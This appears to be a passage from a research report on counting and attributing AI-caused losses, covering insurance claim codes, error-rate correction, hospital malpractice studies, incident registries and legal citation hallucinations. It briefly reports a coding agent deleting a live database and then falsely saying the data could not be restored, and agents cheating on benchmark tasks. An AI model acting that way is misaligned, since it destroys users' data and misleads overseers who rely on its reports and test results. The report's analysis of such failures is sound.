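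PocketOS scores 0 for control, 2 for evidence and 1 for insurance. Its control score is 0 because a written instruction was the main barrier between the agent and the live database. The Replit coding agent that deleted a database in 2025 gets the same scores. That agent wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data, which shows why investigators should rely on logs and not on an agent's own explanation.

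The Air Canada case scores 1 on all three measures, and Leung and colleagues classify it as "unreconstructable". The customer kept the chatbot's answer, but the public decision doesn't show that the airline submitted any record of the model or its sources. Air Canada may still have had such records.

Only the evidence score bears directly on whether AI caused a loss. A control score of 0 means that no technical control would have stopped the AI, which is also true of many systems that have never caused harm. Researchers who count only well-documented losses would miss more failures at companies that keep poor logs, and those companies may well have more failures.

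Leung and colleagues scored their examples from public reports. They have not tested the framework on insurance claims or checked whether different people would give the same scores. They warn that companies may keep only favourable records if insurers start to reward high scores.

Vendors hold much of the evidence. A company that uses an AI feature in its office software usually can't see which model version produced an output or what safety filter was active. Leung and colleagues recommend contracts that require vendors to disclose the version, keep logs and hand over records after an incident. An investigator rarely needs a copy of the model, but may need one if the parties disagree about how it behaves.

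European law only partly solves this problem. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically so that investigators can reconstruct how they functioned, but it doesn't define a way to prove which version of a model was running. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) identifies further gaps. Companies must keep logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control, and the Act sets no minimum content for the logs of most kinds of high-risk system. It also treats a model and several connected tools as one system, so a company can comply without recording which component caused an error.

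Six months is a short time to keep logs for a legal dispute. The tribunal decided the Air Canada case 15 months after the chatbot's answer. A prompt complaint should lead a company to preserve the relevant logs, but if a client discovered a tax error two years later, the logs would probably be gone.

### When an allegation is enough

An allegation that AI was involved can affect insurance coverage before anyone has investigated the cause of a loss. Berkley's exclusion applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. CSIS points out that a plaintiff would only have to assert that AI was involved, however weakly, for the insurer to invoke the exclusion.

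Suppose an accountant makes a tax error in a spreadsheet, and the client sues, alleging that the accountant relied on AI. Under Berkley's wording, the insurer could refuse to defend the accountant and record the claim as excluded because of AI. If he then settles because he can't afford to fight the suit, the record may never be corrected.

Jergler reports that the exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to identify content that someone else made with AI. It could therefore exclude a lawsuit that blames executives for a deepfake fraud, even if their company used no AI. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a similarly broad exclusion from an insurer other than Berkley, for claims "in any way involving" the actual or alleged use of generative AI by the insured. Dubose and Van Houten are lawyers who represent policyholders in disputes with insurers,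 so they have an interest in stressing the danger of such exclusions.

Like Berkley's exclusion, standard pollution exclusions refer to "alleged" events, and US liability insurers often have to decide whether to defend a lawsuit from the allegations alone. Courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly, so Berkley might not win every dispute. But an insurer can apply the exclusion without finding out whether AI caused the loss, so its list of excluded claims is poor evidence of AI failures.

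Counting losses by what plaintiffs allege can also miss some that AI caused. A plaintiff usually wants the defendant's insurance to cover her loss, because that makes payment more likely. If her lawyer knows that the policy excludes losses involving AI, he may describe the error as ordinary negligence and leave AI out of the complaint.

### Correcting an imperfect label

When AI-caused claims are rare, false labels can outnumber correct ones even if the false-positive rate is low. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims, of which AI caused 100. If the insurer labels 40% of those as AI-caused and wrongly labels 1% of the others the same way, it will have 40 correct labels and 99 false ones.

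| | AI caused the loss | AI did not cause the loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as AI | 40 | 99 | 139 |
| Not labelled as AI | 60 | 9,801 | 9,861 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The total of 139 looks reasonably close to the true 100 only because the two kinds of error partly cancel. Only 29% of the labelled claims are correct, so anyone studying them to learn how AI fails would mostly be studying losses that AI didn't cause.

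If the insurer knows both error rates, it can recover the true share of AI-caused claims:

true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of AI-caused claims that the label catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of other claims that it wrongly marks. Here the calculation is:

(1.39% − 1%) / (40% − 1%) = 0.39% / 39% = 1%

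One per cent of 10,000 claims is 100, the correct number. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the true rate is 1% but the insurer believes it is 0.8%, it will estimate 151 AI-caused claims; if it believes the rate is 1.2%, it will estimate 49. Chance adds more uncertainty, because handlers won't mislabel exactly 99 claims every time. Even if the insurer knew both error rates exactly, its estimate would usually fall between about 44 and 156.

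A change in how well handlers identify AI-caused claims can also look like a change in how often AI causes losses. If the number of AI-caused claims doubled to 200, the insurer would label 178 claims as AI-caused. If the number stayed at 100 but training doubled the share that handlers catch to 80%, the insurer would label 179. The total rises by almost 30% in both cases, so an outsider who saw only the total couldn't tell which had happened.

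A new exclusion could have an even larger effect. Suppose it gives handlers a reason to look for any mention of AI, and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3%. They would then label 337 claims as AI-caused, and still only 40 of those labels would be correct. An analyst who corrected this total with the old error rates would estimate 608 AI-caused claims, about six times the true number.

The insurer could read all 139 labelled files and a random 1,000 of the others instead of relying on old error rates. It would expect to find that 40 of the labels are correct and that the sample contains about six missed cases. Scaling those six up to all 9,861 unlabelled claims gives about 59 missed cases, for a total of about 99. The 95% range is still wide, at roughly 62 to 169, but the insurer doesn't have to guess how accurate its handlers are.

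### Better claim codes and forensic reports

A single box marked "AI" can't capture these distinctions. Insurers could use a few separate fields, each with an entry for cases that nobody has investigated:

| Field | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| AI involvement | Confirmed, alleged, none found, not checked |
| Whose AI | The policyholder's, a supplier's, an attacker's, unknown |
| Role in the loss | Substantial cause, minor cause, no causal role, unknown |
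| Part that failed | Model, product, set-up, human check, several, unknown |
| Basis for the judgment | One party's statement, partial logs, full records |
| Would a person have made the error? | Probably, probably not, unknown |

With these fields, an analyst could leave out deepfake frauds and unproved allegations without rereading every file. The extra work would be modest, at about 830 hours for 10,000 claims if each took five minutes.

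Trout and colleagues recommend that industry bodies such as the Lloyd's Market Association write standard templates for reporting incidents and claims, so that records from different insurers can be compared. Leung and colleagues offer a similar template for public incidents, in which researchers explain each score and list the evidence they still need. Two people should code a sample of files independently, but simple agreement between them would prove little, because two handlers who each attributed a random 1% of claims to AI would agree on 98% of them.

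Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a forensic report before settling major claims. The report would cover the system's design and training data, the circumstances and inputs that led to the error, and where the AI's observation, reasoning or action went wrong. It could also examine the company's decisions, such as whether managers ignored warnings from tests. Finding only that "the chatbot hallucinated" would not be enough, because a flawed instruction and a malicious prompt need different remedies.

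Such reports would be too expensive for most claims, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge. If each cost $40,000, an insurer would spend almost $5.6 million investigating all 139 labelled claims in the example. Reading the files for those claims and the 1,000 others, at two hours each and $100 an hour, would cost about $228,000. The insurer could afford to read every file each year and save full investigations for large losses and a few randomly chosen small ones, so that it doesn't learn about causes only from large losses.

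Keeping the evidence also creates a privacy risk, because logs often contain personal data. Leung and colleagues suggest that companies keep only what they need to reconstruct a loss, replace names with codes, and delete the records once the deadlines for claims have passed.

Legal risk may be a bigger obstacle than money. A thorough report can become evidence of negligence, and Trout and colleagues warn that companies may suppress its findings on their lawyers' advice, as some have after cyberattacks. They propose changing liability and disclosure rules so that companies have less reason to hide or destroy what they learn. They also note that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices and safety standards, when the model may already be out of date. Insurers could share the basic codes, marked as provisional, as soon as they open a file, and correct them when the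 investigation ends.

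## How many failures leave no public record?

Better labels would help insurers count the AI losses that reach them, but not the failures that never lead to a claim, a complaint or a news story. To count those, researchers have to look for them directly instead of waiting for reports. Medical researchers did this for hospital injuries more than 30 years ago, and their results show how much claims records can miss.

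### Matching hospital records to malpractice claims

The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined a random sample of 31,429 patients who left hospitals in New York State in 1984. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) compared the injuries doctors found in these patients' medical records with the patients' malpractice claims.

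According to the paper, which the Congressional Record reprinted in 1995, trained staff first checked 30,195 records for 18 warning signs of an injury and referred about a quarter of the records to doctors. Two doctors separately read each referred record and judged whether treatment had injured the patient and whether the care had fallen below the standard expected of an average practitioner. A third doctor settled disagreements about injuries. An injury counted only if it prolonged the patient's stay or left a disability after discharge. The doctors found 280 injuries from negligent care, which corresponds to about 1% of hospital stays in the state.

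The researchers looked for malpractice claims only after reviewing the hospital stays. New York required insurers and hospitals to report such claims, so the team could search a state database by name, address, age and hospital. They found 47 claims about those stays.

| What the reviewers found | Patients | Claims | Estimated share who claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | 22,378 | 12 | 0.05% |
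| Warning signs, but no injury from treatment | 6,275 | 14 | 0.18% |
| Possible injury from treatment, but less than likely | 335 | 3 | 0.30% |
| Injury from treatment, but no negligence | 853 | 10 | 0.79% |
| Injury from negligent treatment | 280 | 8 | 1.53% |

The last percentage is lower than eight divided by 280 because the researchers weighted the sample to represent the whole state. About one negligent injury in 65 led to a claim, but with only eight claims, the true share could be between almost zero and 3.2%.

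A cruder method would have given a much higher figure. The researchers estimated that New York had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims that year. Dividing claims by negligent injuries suggests that 13% of those injuries led to a claim, but this assumes that every claim followed a negligent injury. The doctors had found negligence in only eight of the 47 cases. Dividing a count of AI claims by an estimate of AI failures risks the same mistake.

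Some of the other 39 claims may have had a basis. In at least seven, one doctor had found negligence and the other had not, and a court might have agreed with the doctor who found it. Baker (2005), in *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, argues that the sample of claims was too small to show that most claims lack a basis.

Other reviews have found quite different shares of valid claims. A New Jersey insurer judged the doctor's care indefensible in 25% of 8,231 closed claims and unclear in another 13%, according to a second paper in the Congressional Record. For Studdert (2006), doctors read 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. The results reported in California Healthline's *About 40% of Malpractice Claims Groundless* imply that medical errors led to roughly 60% of them. The share evidently depends a great deal on who reviews the claims and what evidence the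 reviewers have.

The other main finding is that most people injured by poor care never claim, and Baker considers it well supported. The New York totals strongly support it, because even if all 3,570 claims had been valid, about 87% of negligent injuries would have led to no claim.

In *An “Epidemic” of Medical Malpractice?*, Richard Anderson, the chairman of a malpractice insurer, raises a more basic objection. He points out that the reviewers often disagreed, and that a second team of doctors who read 318 of the same records did not pick out the same injuries. This is a serious problem for judging individual cases, but it matters less for the overall share of negligent injuries that led to claims, because the second team found injuries at about the same rate. If one doctor's opinion had been enough to establish negligence, that share would have been almost unchanged, at 1.51%.

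### The same gap in other places and records

In *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000) repeated the study with 14,700 records from 1992. They estimated that 2.5% of negligent injuries led to a claim. Again, the reviewers had found no negligence in most of the matched claims (14 of 18).

Comparing California with Utah shows how misleading claim counts can be. California had 17.4 malpractice claims per 100 doctors a year in the 1970s, compared with 7.1 in Utah in 1992, yet California's rate of negligent injuries was slightly lower (0.79 per 100 hospital stays, against 0.90). Some of the gap in claims may reflect how many patients each doctor treated, but California was also in a malpractice crisis, when people were unusually ready to sue.

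Claimants weren't typical of injured patients either. In Colorado, the negligently injured patients who did not claim were more likely than claimants to be over 75, to receive public health insurance and to have only a minor disability. Claims alone would therefore give a distorted picture of who was injured and how badly.

Hospitals' own incident systems should catch more, since staff can file an internal report without a lawyer. The US health department's inspector general tested this with a similar method. Auditors identified harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, then asked the hospitals about 266 of those events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems and that the auditors couldn't tell for another 16%. The hospitals had definitely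 recorded the other 94 events.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospital staff often left events unrecorded because they did not consider them harm, and that many hospitals defined harm narrowly. A company that logs a chatbot error only when a customer loses money would miss failures for the same reason.

Hospitals reported only 12 of the 266 events the auditors had asked about, or 4.5%, to outside bodies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* shows that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded events, and that they reported five of those 15. They reported the other seven voluntarily.

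### What carries over to AI

The 1.5% figure itself doesn't apply to AI. It describes injuries, so it should be compared with harmful AI failures, not all wrong answers. In the invented chatbot example, somebody also pursued 1.5% of harmful failures (15 of 1,000), but the match is a coincidence.

The true share for AI could be higher or lower. A customer who doesn't get a promised refund knows that something went wrong, while a patient may never realise that better care would have prevented a complication. But hospital patients know who treated them, and the hospital keeps a record, whereas someone harmed by an automated decision may not know that AI was involved.

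The study's method carries over much better. Chatbot logs may even be easier to audit than paper medical records, because a reviewer can read the whole conversation, whereas the New York doctors had to infer what happened at the bedside from other people's notes.

### How to audit a sample of uses

Suppose a company's chatbot has a million conversations a year and the company receives 600 complaints about wrong answers. Staff check a random sample of 2,000 conversations by looking up the correct answers, and they find failures in 40, or 2%. That rate suggests about 20,000 failures over the year.

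The company could then check how many of the 40 failures led to a complaint. If one did, the best estimate of the reporting share would be 2.5%, but the true share could be from about 0.1% to 13%. Complaints are so rare that the company would have to review tens of thousands of conversations to estimate the share precisely this way.

It would be much cheaper to check the complaints too. Suppose staff review 200 of the 600 and find that 60% describe real failures. That suggests 360 valid complaints, and the reporting share is:

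360 / 20,000 = 1.8%

After 2,200 reviews, the 95% range narrows to about 1.3% to 2.5%. The calculation assumes that each complaint concerns a different failure. The company also has to check the complaints, since using all 600 would have given a share of 3%.

The company could save more time by screening conversations first, as the Harvard team did, but it would need to check some of the conversations the screen passed. Suppose software flags 10,000 of 100,000 conversations as suspicious, and reviewers find 1,500 failures among them. If just 1% of the other 90,000 contain failures, the screen has missed 900, more than a third of all the failures.

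Missing logs can also bias an audit. The Harvard team later found 580 records that hospitals could not find at first. Claims were six times as common among these patients, although the numbers were small enough for chance to explain the difference. A hospital's lawyers may have had some of the files. A company may likewise have moved the logs of disputed conversations out of its ordinary archive. Auditors should therefore start from a complete list of conversations and look into any gaps.

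Finally, reviewers should not know whether a conversation led to harm. The New Jersey paper in the Congressional Record cites a study in which the patient's outcome strongly influenced doctors' opinions of the care. A reviewer who knows that a customer lost $10,000 may judge an ambiguous answer more harshly than a reviewer who doesn't know.

### What two overlapping lists can reveal

Outsiders usually can't audit a company's logs, but they may be able to estimate how many failures went unrecorded by comparing two lists of incidents. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark and release some animals, then count how many of them turn up in a second catch.

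Suppose one list contains 60 AI failures, another contains 45, and 15 appear on both. The second list includes 15 of the 60 failures on the first, or 25%. If it also includes 25% of all failures, its 45 entries imply a total of 180:

total = (60 × 45) / 15 = 180

The two lists contain 90 different failures between them, so an estimated 90 more are on neither list. Because the overlap is so small, chance alone gives the estimated total of 180 a 95% range of roughly 135 to 270.

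The method works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to appear on the other. Most public lists of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so this condition rarely holds. Suppose there really are 180 failures, but newspapers cover only 90 of them and both lists take all their entries from newspapers. If the first list has 60 of the 90 and the second has 45, they should share about 30. The estimate is then:

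(60 × 45) / 30 = 90

The 90 failures that newspapers covered are only half the true total. More searching through the same newspapers would not reveal the other 90.

Other problems push the estimate up. If a company pays customers to settle in confidence, those cases are less likely to reach the press, so a list of settlements and a list of news stories will overlap too little. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If an analyst recognises only 10 of the 15 shared failures in the first example, perhaps because reports of the same failure give different dates, the estimate rises from 180 to 270.

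Researchers can add a third list and use statistical models to allow for some kinds of dependence between lists, but they still have to make assumptions about failures that appear on none of them. A better solution is to use a random audit as one of the lists. Whether a failure appears in the audit then depends only on chance, so its appearance there can't be related to newspaper coverage.

### A registry that offers no failure rate

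*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports about AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools or in the physical world. A search of 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, produced 602 candidate entries. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026.

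The researchers require each record to have a source they could retrieve and a quotation that supports it. They also separate *realised harm*, in which an event affected a real person or organisation, from demonstrations that harm was possible. Of the 336 records in their main group, in which a generative AI system took an action, 81 (24%) involved realised harm.

The 24% depends mostly on how the events became public, as the figures for all 487 records show, so it does not measure how likely an agent is to cause harm.

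| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or vendor disclosed a security flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated a problem | 86 | 3 |

If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the harmful share of the main group would fall from 24% to 19%, even though agents had harmed the same number of people. One security researcher's website, Embrace the Red, is the largest source of records in the group. Without its records, the harmful share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

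The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent. Harm occurred in 54% of the main group's records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about assistants. This gap is weak evidence against autonomy, because most of the assistant records are about security flaws that researchers disclosed before anyone was hurt. Among recorded failures without an attacker, all four involving assistants caused harm, as did 13 of the 16 involving fully autonomous systems.

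Kumar and colleagues refuse to estimate failure rates for several reasons. They don't know how many agents companies use or how many tasks the agents complete. Their counts also depend on who publishes, so a vendor with a good disclosure programme can appear to have more problems than a secretive one. Safeguards rarely make the news when they work. A campaign that affects thousands of people gets one record, the same as an accident that affects one company.

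They also reject using their duplicates to estimate how many events are missing. Their sources overlap and aren't random samples, and an event that nobody disclosed can't appear in any of them. This is the same problem as with the newspapers, except that this collection draws on 17 kinds of source instead of two lists.

The researchers' employer, Anaconda, sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this conflict of interest could affect which events they collected and how they classified them. A high failure rate would have suited Anaconda, so it is somewhat reassuring that the researchers refused to publish a rate. The 92 failures that involved no attacker are the most relevant records for estimating reliability, but they are best used as examples of what can go wrong.

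### Dividing incidents by use

Trout and colleagues dealt with the missing denominator differently, calculating that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. They wanted a rate like road deaths per mile driven, but gave only a trend because their sources count such different things.

They built an index of incidents from four series and an index of use from five.

| Incidents | Use |
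|---|---|
| Generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's moderation actions, notices from users and authorities, and child-safety reports | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits about generative AI | Tokens, the fragments of text and other data that models process |
| | Companies' spending on access to models through APIs, counted twice |

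An API lets one company's software use another company's model. The researchers counted API spending twice because the other four series mostly reflect consumer use.

The incident index and the use index are each an average of series divided by their 2023 values, so that all of them start at one. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the use index 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level.

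To test the result, they recalculated it with one series removed at a time. The 2025 ratio ranged from 11% to 31% of its starting level. When they removed two at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception left only the two companies' own figures in the incident index, and these have very little data for 2023.

The tests are good evidence that no single series produced the decline. They can't rule out a fall in the share of failures that get reported, although that share would have to drop to about a fifth of its 2023 level to explain the whole decline.

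Hospitals offer one comparison for judging whether such a large change is plausible in two years. Their incident systems missed 86% of harm events in the inspector general's 2012 report and 49% in the 2025 report, according to TechTarget. Allowing for the unclear cases, the share they caught rose from 14% to between 35% and 51%, a factor of 2.5 to 3.6 in more than a decade. A fivefold change in two years would be remarkable by that standard, but journalists can lose interest in a new technology much faster than hospitals change their procedures. The decline therefore probably reflects some real improvement, though nobody can tell how much.

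A bigger problem is that two of the incident index's four series, the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly describe users who tried to misuse a model or broke the rules, so they have little to do with failures.

Trout and colleagues argue that these figures make their result conservative because the figures include harms that the companies prevented. But prevented harms would make the decline look too small only if their share of the figures had grown. A constant share would cancel out when the researchers divided by the 2023 value.

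The measures of use also have problems. Token counts can grow faster than the number of tasks people give to AI, because reasoning models use many more tokens to answer the same question and Google's count includes the AI that runs with its search engine. Spending has the opposite bias because the price of a token has fallen.

The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection may have hidden some of the improvement, but the size of the decline still depends heavily on which series researchers choose.

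### Lawsuits and spending

Trout and colleagues also compared the number of lawsuits with companies' spending on AI models. They started with George Washington University's database and removed duplicates and cases about older kinds of AI, which left 173 suits from 2023 to 2025. Annual filings roughly tripled over that period while spending grew 25-fold, so lawsuits per dollar spent fell by 88%.

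This is weak evidence that AI became more reliable, because many of the suits concern training data, and the number of such disputes doesn't grow as customers use the model more. A publisher can sue a developer once over pirated books, whether the developer earns $1 million or $25 million from the model.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 20 suits in 2023, 19 about training and one about a wrong answer. By 2025 spending has grown 25-fold, suits about training have risen to 35, and suits about wrong answers have risen to 25, in line with spending. The total has tripled to 60, so suits per dollar spent have fallen by 88%, even though the rate of suits about wrong answers hasn't changed.

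A better comparison would count only lawsuits about the output of deployed systems and divide that count by how much those systems are used. There are probably too few such suits to show a reliable trend yet.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs the lead author, produced the analysis. The company benefits if customers worry enough about AI to buy cover, but also if insurers believe AI is becoming safe enough to insure. The falling ratio supports the second belief. However, the appendix gives an unusually frank account of the analysis's weaknesses, including that three years of data can't establish a statistically significant trend.

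### Systems that could bring more failures to light

CSIS uses the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1976, as its model for an AI incident database. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person responsible reports them within ten days.

This gives people a good reason to report, but it also makes the number of reports hard to interpret, because a pilot who fears a penalty is more likely to report than one who doesn't. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA itself warns against using the reports to estimate how often incidents happen or whether they are becoming more common. A similar system for AI could uncover new kinds of failure without producing a failure rate.

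The American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project in the 1980s. Doctors read insurers' files on closed malpractice claims and recorded what had gone wrong on a standard form. Many of the worst injuries involved breathing problems that better monitoring might have caught. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to cause a sharp fall in deaths, although anaesthetists were also adopting better equipment and drugs.

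The project didn't know how many anaesthetics doctors gave in total, so its files couldn't show how risky anaesthesia was. The files were still useful, because doctors can prevent a common type of accident without knowing its exact rate. AI insurers could help prevent common failures in the same way with only a few hundred well-documented claims, if they were willing to pool them.

Insurers have often refused to share such data because they hope it will give them a pricing advantage. Trout and colleagues think this reason is weaker for AI, since data about a model may go out of date within months. They also argue that error rates are less sensitive than data on cyberattacks, because error rates neither help attackers nor identify customers. That is true, but a vendor may still worry that its competitors or a plaintiff's lawyer will use the figures. Cyber insurers did not set up their own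 data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, until 2021.

For severe incidents, Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure. Some legal duties already exist, but they cover only a small part of the problem:

- **European Union, high-risk systems.** Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those rules by up to 16 months, so this duty may not apply yet.
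- **European Union, general-purpose models.** Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.
- **California.** A 2025 law known as SB 53, with a start date of 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

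None of these duties would cover an ordinary wrong answer like the one Jake Moffatt received from Air Canada's chatbot. Even for serious incidents, a legal duty doesn't guarantee a report. The hospitals reported only five of 15 events, and HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that US nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and put a resident in hospital.

A regulator could use the inspector general's method to measure compliance. It would draw a random sample of AI tasks from companies' logs, have experts look for failures, and check which ones the companies had recorded and reported. Serious incidents are so rare that it would need to take extra samples from high-risk uses, such as medical advice or payments, and weight the results accordingly. It could publish the share of failures that companies had reported alongside the total number of reports, and repeat the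 audit every year or two. If reports doubled, outsiders could then tell whether AI was failing more often or companies were reporting a larger share of failures.

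## How do loss records compare with benchmark results?

Few companies check random samples of their AI's work and publish what they find. Developers and researchers do publish benchmark results, which include the total number of attempts, a figure that loss records usually lack. If a chatbot gets 30 of 1,000 test questions wrong, its failure rate on that test is 3%, and anyone who has the questions can repeat the measurement.

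A company still can't assume that 3% of its own customers will get wrong answers, let alone that 3% will lose money.

| | Benchmark failure rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The test's designers choose them | Customers and staff bring them |
| Human check | Usually none, so the system's own answer counts | Someone may correct the error before it does harm |
| Cost | A trivial error usually counts as much as a ruinous one | Only errors that cost somebody money count |
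| Amount of use | Known exactly | Usually unknown, though robotaxi operators log their miles |

The choice of task can greatly change the result. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 test by Dahl and colleagues, who asked chatbots about federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o draft legal documents, and it fabricated 1.23% of its case citations. GPT-4o was a newer model, but the two studies also used different tasks and counted different errors.

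Test scores can also be too high, because an agent may find a way to pass a test without doing the task. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), has urged evaluators to check the transcripts of test runs for cheating. If an agent passes 850 of 1,000 tasks but cheats on 60 of those, its failure rate is 21%, not 15%.

### Success once and success every time

Most benchmarks report how often a system succeeds on one attempt, but a company may need it to succeed every time. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is:

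0.9⁸ = 0.43, or 43%

Repeated attempts at the same request may not be independent. One agent might fail 10% of its attempts at random, while another might always succeed on 90% of requests and always fail on the rest. Both score 90% when each request is tried once, but when each is tried eight times, the first agent gets all eight right on 43% of requests and the second on 90%.

Their losses would differ too. The random agent's errors are scattered among customers, and a customer who asks again will probably get a correct answer. The consistent agent gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, so one flaw could lead to hundreds of claims. But a company can reproduce that flaw, which makes it easier to find and fix.

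An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete a 100-step task 90% of the time, but an 800-step task only 45% of the time. Trout and colleagues write that the length of task agents can complete without help is doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. They conclude from several studies that agents are becoming more reliable, meaning more consistent, robust and predictable, but that their capabilities are growing faster. If companies therefore give agents longer tasks, a larger share of tasks could fail even as agents make fewer mistakes per step.

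### Checking real work

Researchers can avoid artificial tasks by checking what people produce with AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers from four online archives. The number of references to non-existent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

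Even if all 111 million references had come from 2025, that would be 0.13% of them, so the true share for the year must be higher. Unlike a benchmark result, this share counts the many references that people wrote without AI and leaves out errors that authors removed.

### Fabricated citations in tests and in court

Legal work allows an unusually close comparison between tests and records, because researchers have counted the same error in both.

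Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT that had each been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for documents similar to those in which courts had found fabricated citations. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, and Westlaw, a subscription database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name didn't match the reference. The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated around 25% of their citations, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version and 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

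The higher error rates reported for specialist legal research tools can't be compared with a count of invented cases. TrustCitation, a vendor's website, reports that Stanford researchers found hallucination rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI research tool and 43% for GPT-4. It describes the Westlaw figure as "one in three citations", but the study scored whole answers, and it also counted as hallucinations answers that misstated the law or cited a real source that did not support them.

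The best-known count of such cases in court is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It lists decisions in cases where AI produced hallucinated material, and had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he doesn't track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

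Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* counts about 955 US cases with a documented hallucination out of roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. By comparison, GPT-5.1 fabricated about one citation in 15. Clio sells AI tools to lawyers, so it benefits from a reassuring figure, but the main problem is that the 40 million include millions of cases in which nobody used AI or cited a precedent.

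Federal cases brought by people without lawyers give a fairer comparison, because researchers have measured how many there are and what share of the complaints AI appears to have written. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that self-represented plaintiffs filed 22.3% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. *Pro Se Automation* measured AI use in a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints from 2019 to 2026. The Decoder reports that the detection software Pangram flagged 10.5% of the complaints from 2025 and 18.0% of those from early 2026.

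The table combines these results for one quarter. Two of its inputs are guesses.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Federal cases by self-represented plaintiffs | 8,400 | 22.3% of an average quarter's 37,765 civil filings |
| Share with an AI-written complaint | 18% | Random sample, early 2026 |
| Case citations that AI supplied in each | 11 | Assumed, from the average document in the ChatGPT test |
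| Chance that each citation is fabricated | 1.23% to 6.57% | Test of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 |
| Expected cases with a fabricated citation | 190 to 800 | Calculated, if errors are independent and nobody checks |
| US cases in the database, first quarter of 2026 | 315 | 68% of the 462 cases worldwide |
| Cases among them from this group | 105 | Assumed to be a third |

The 68% comes from Vaquill (2026), which found 1,492 US cases among the 2,184 in the database in October.

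On these numbers, the database contains between one in eight and about half of the cases expected from the test results. If the group makes up only a tenth of the US cases, the range is 4% to 17%. Both ranges are far above the 0.015% reporting share in the invented chatbot example. The difference is plausible because an opponent in court has a strong motive to check citations, which is rare for other AI errors, and a judge may then write about any false ones.

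The AI-written share is the least certain measurement. Pangram flagged one of 800 documents from before 2023, so it seldom mistakes human writing for AI, but it may miss a lot of AI writing. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County in 2026. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. If a third of the federal complaints were also AI-written, the tests would predict 360 to 1,480 cases, and the database would contain a smaller share of them.

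### Checking, missed errors and newer models

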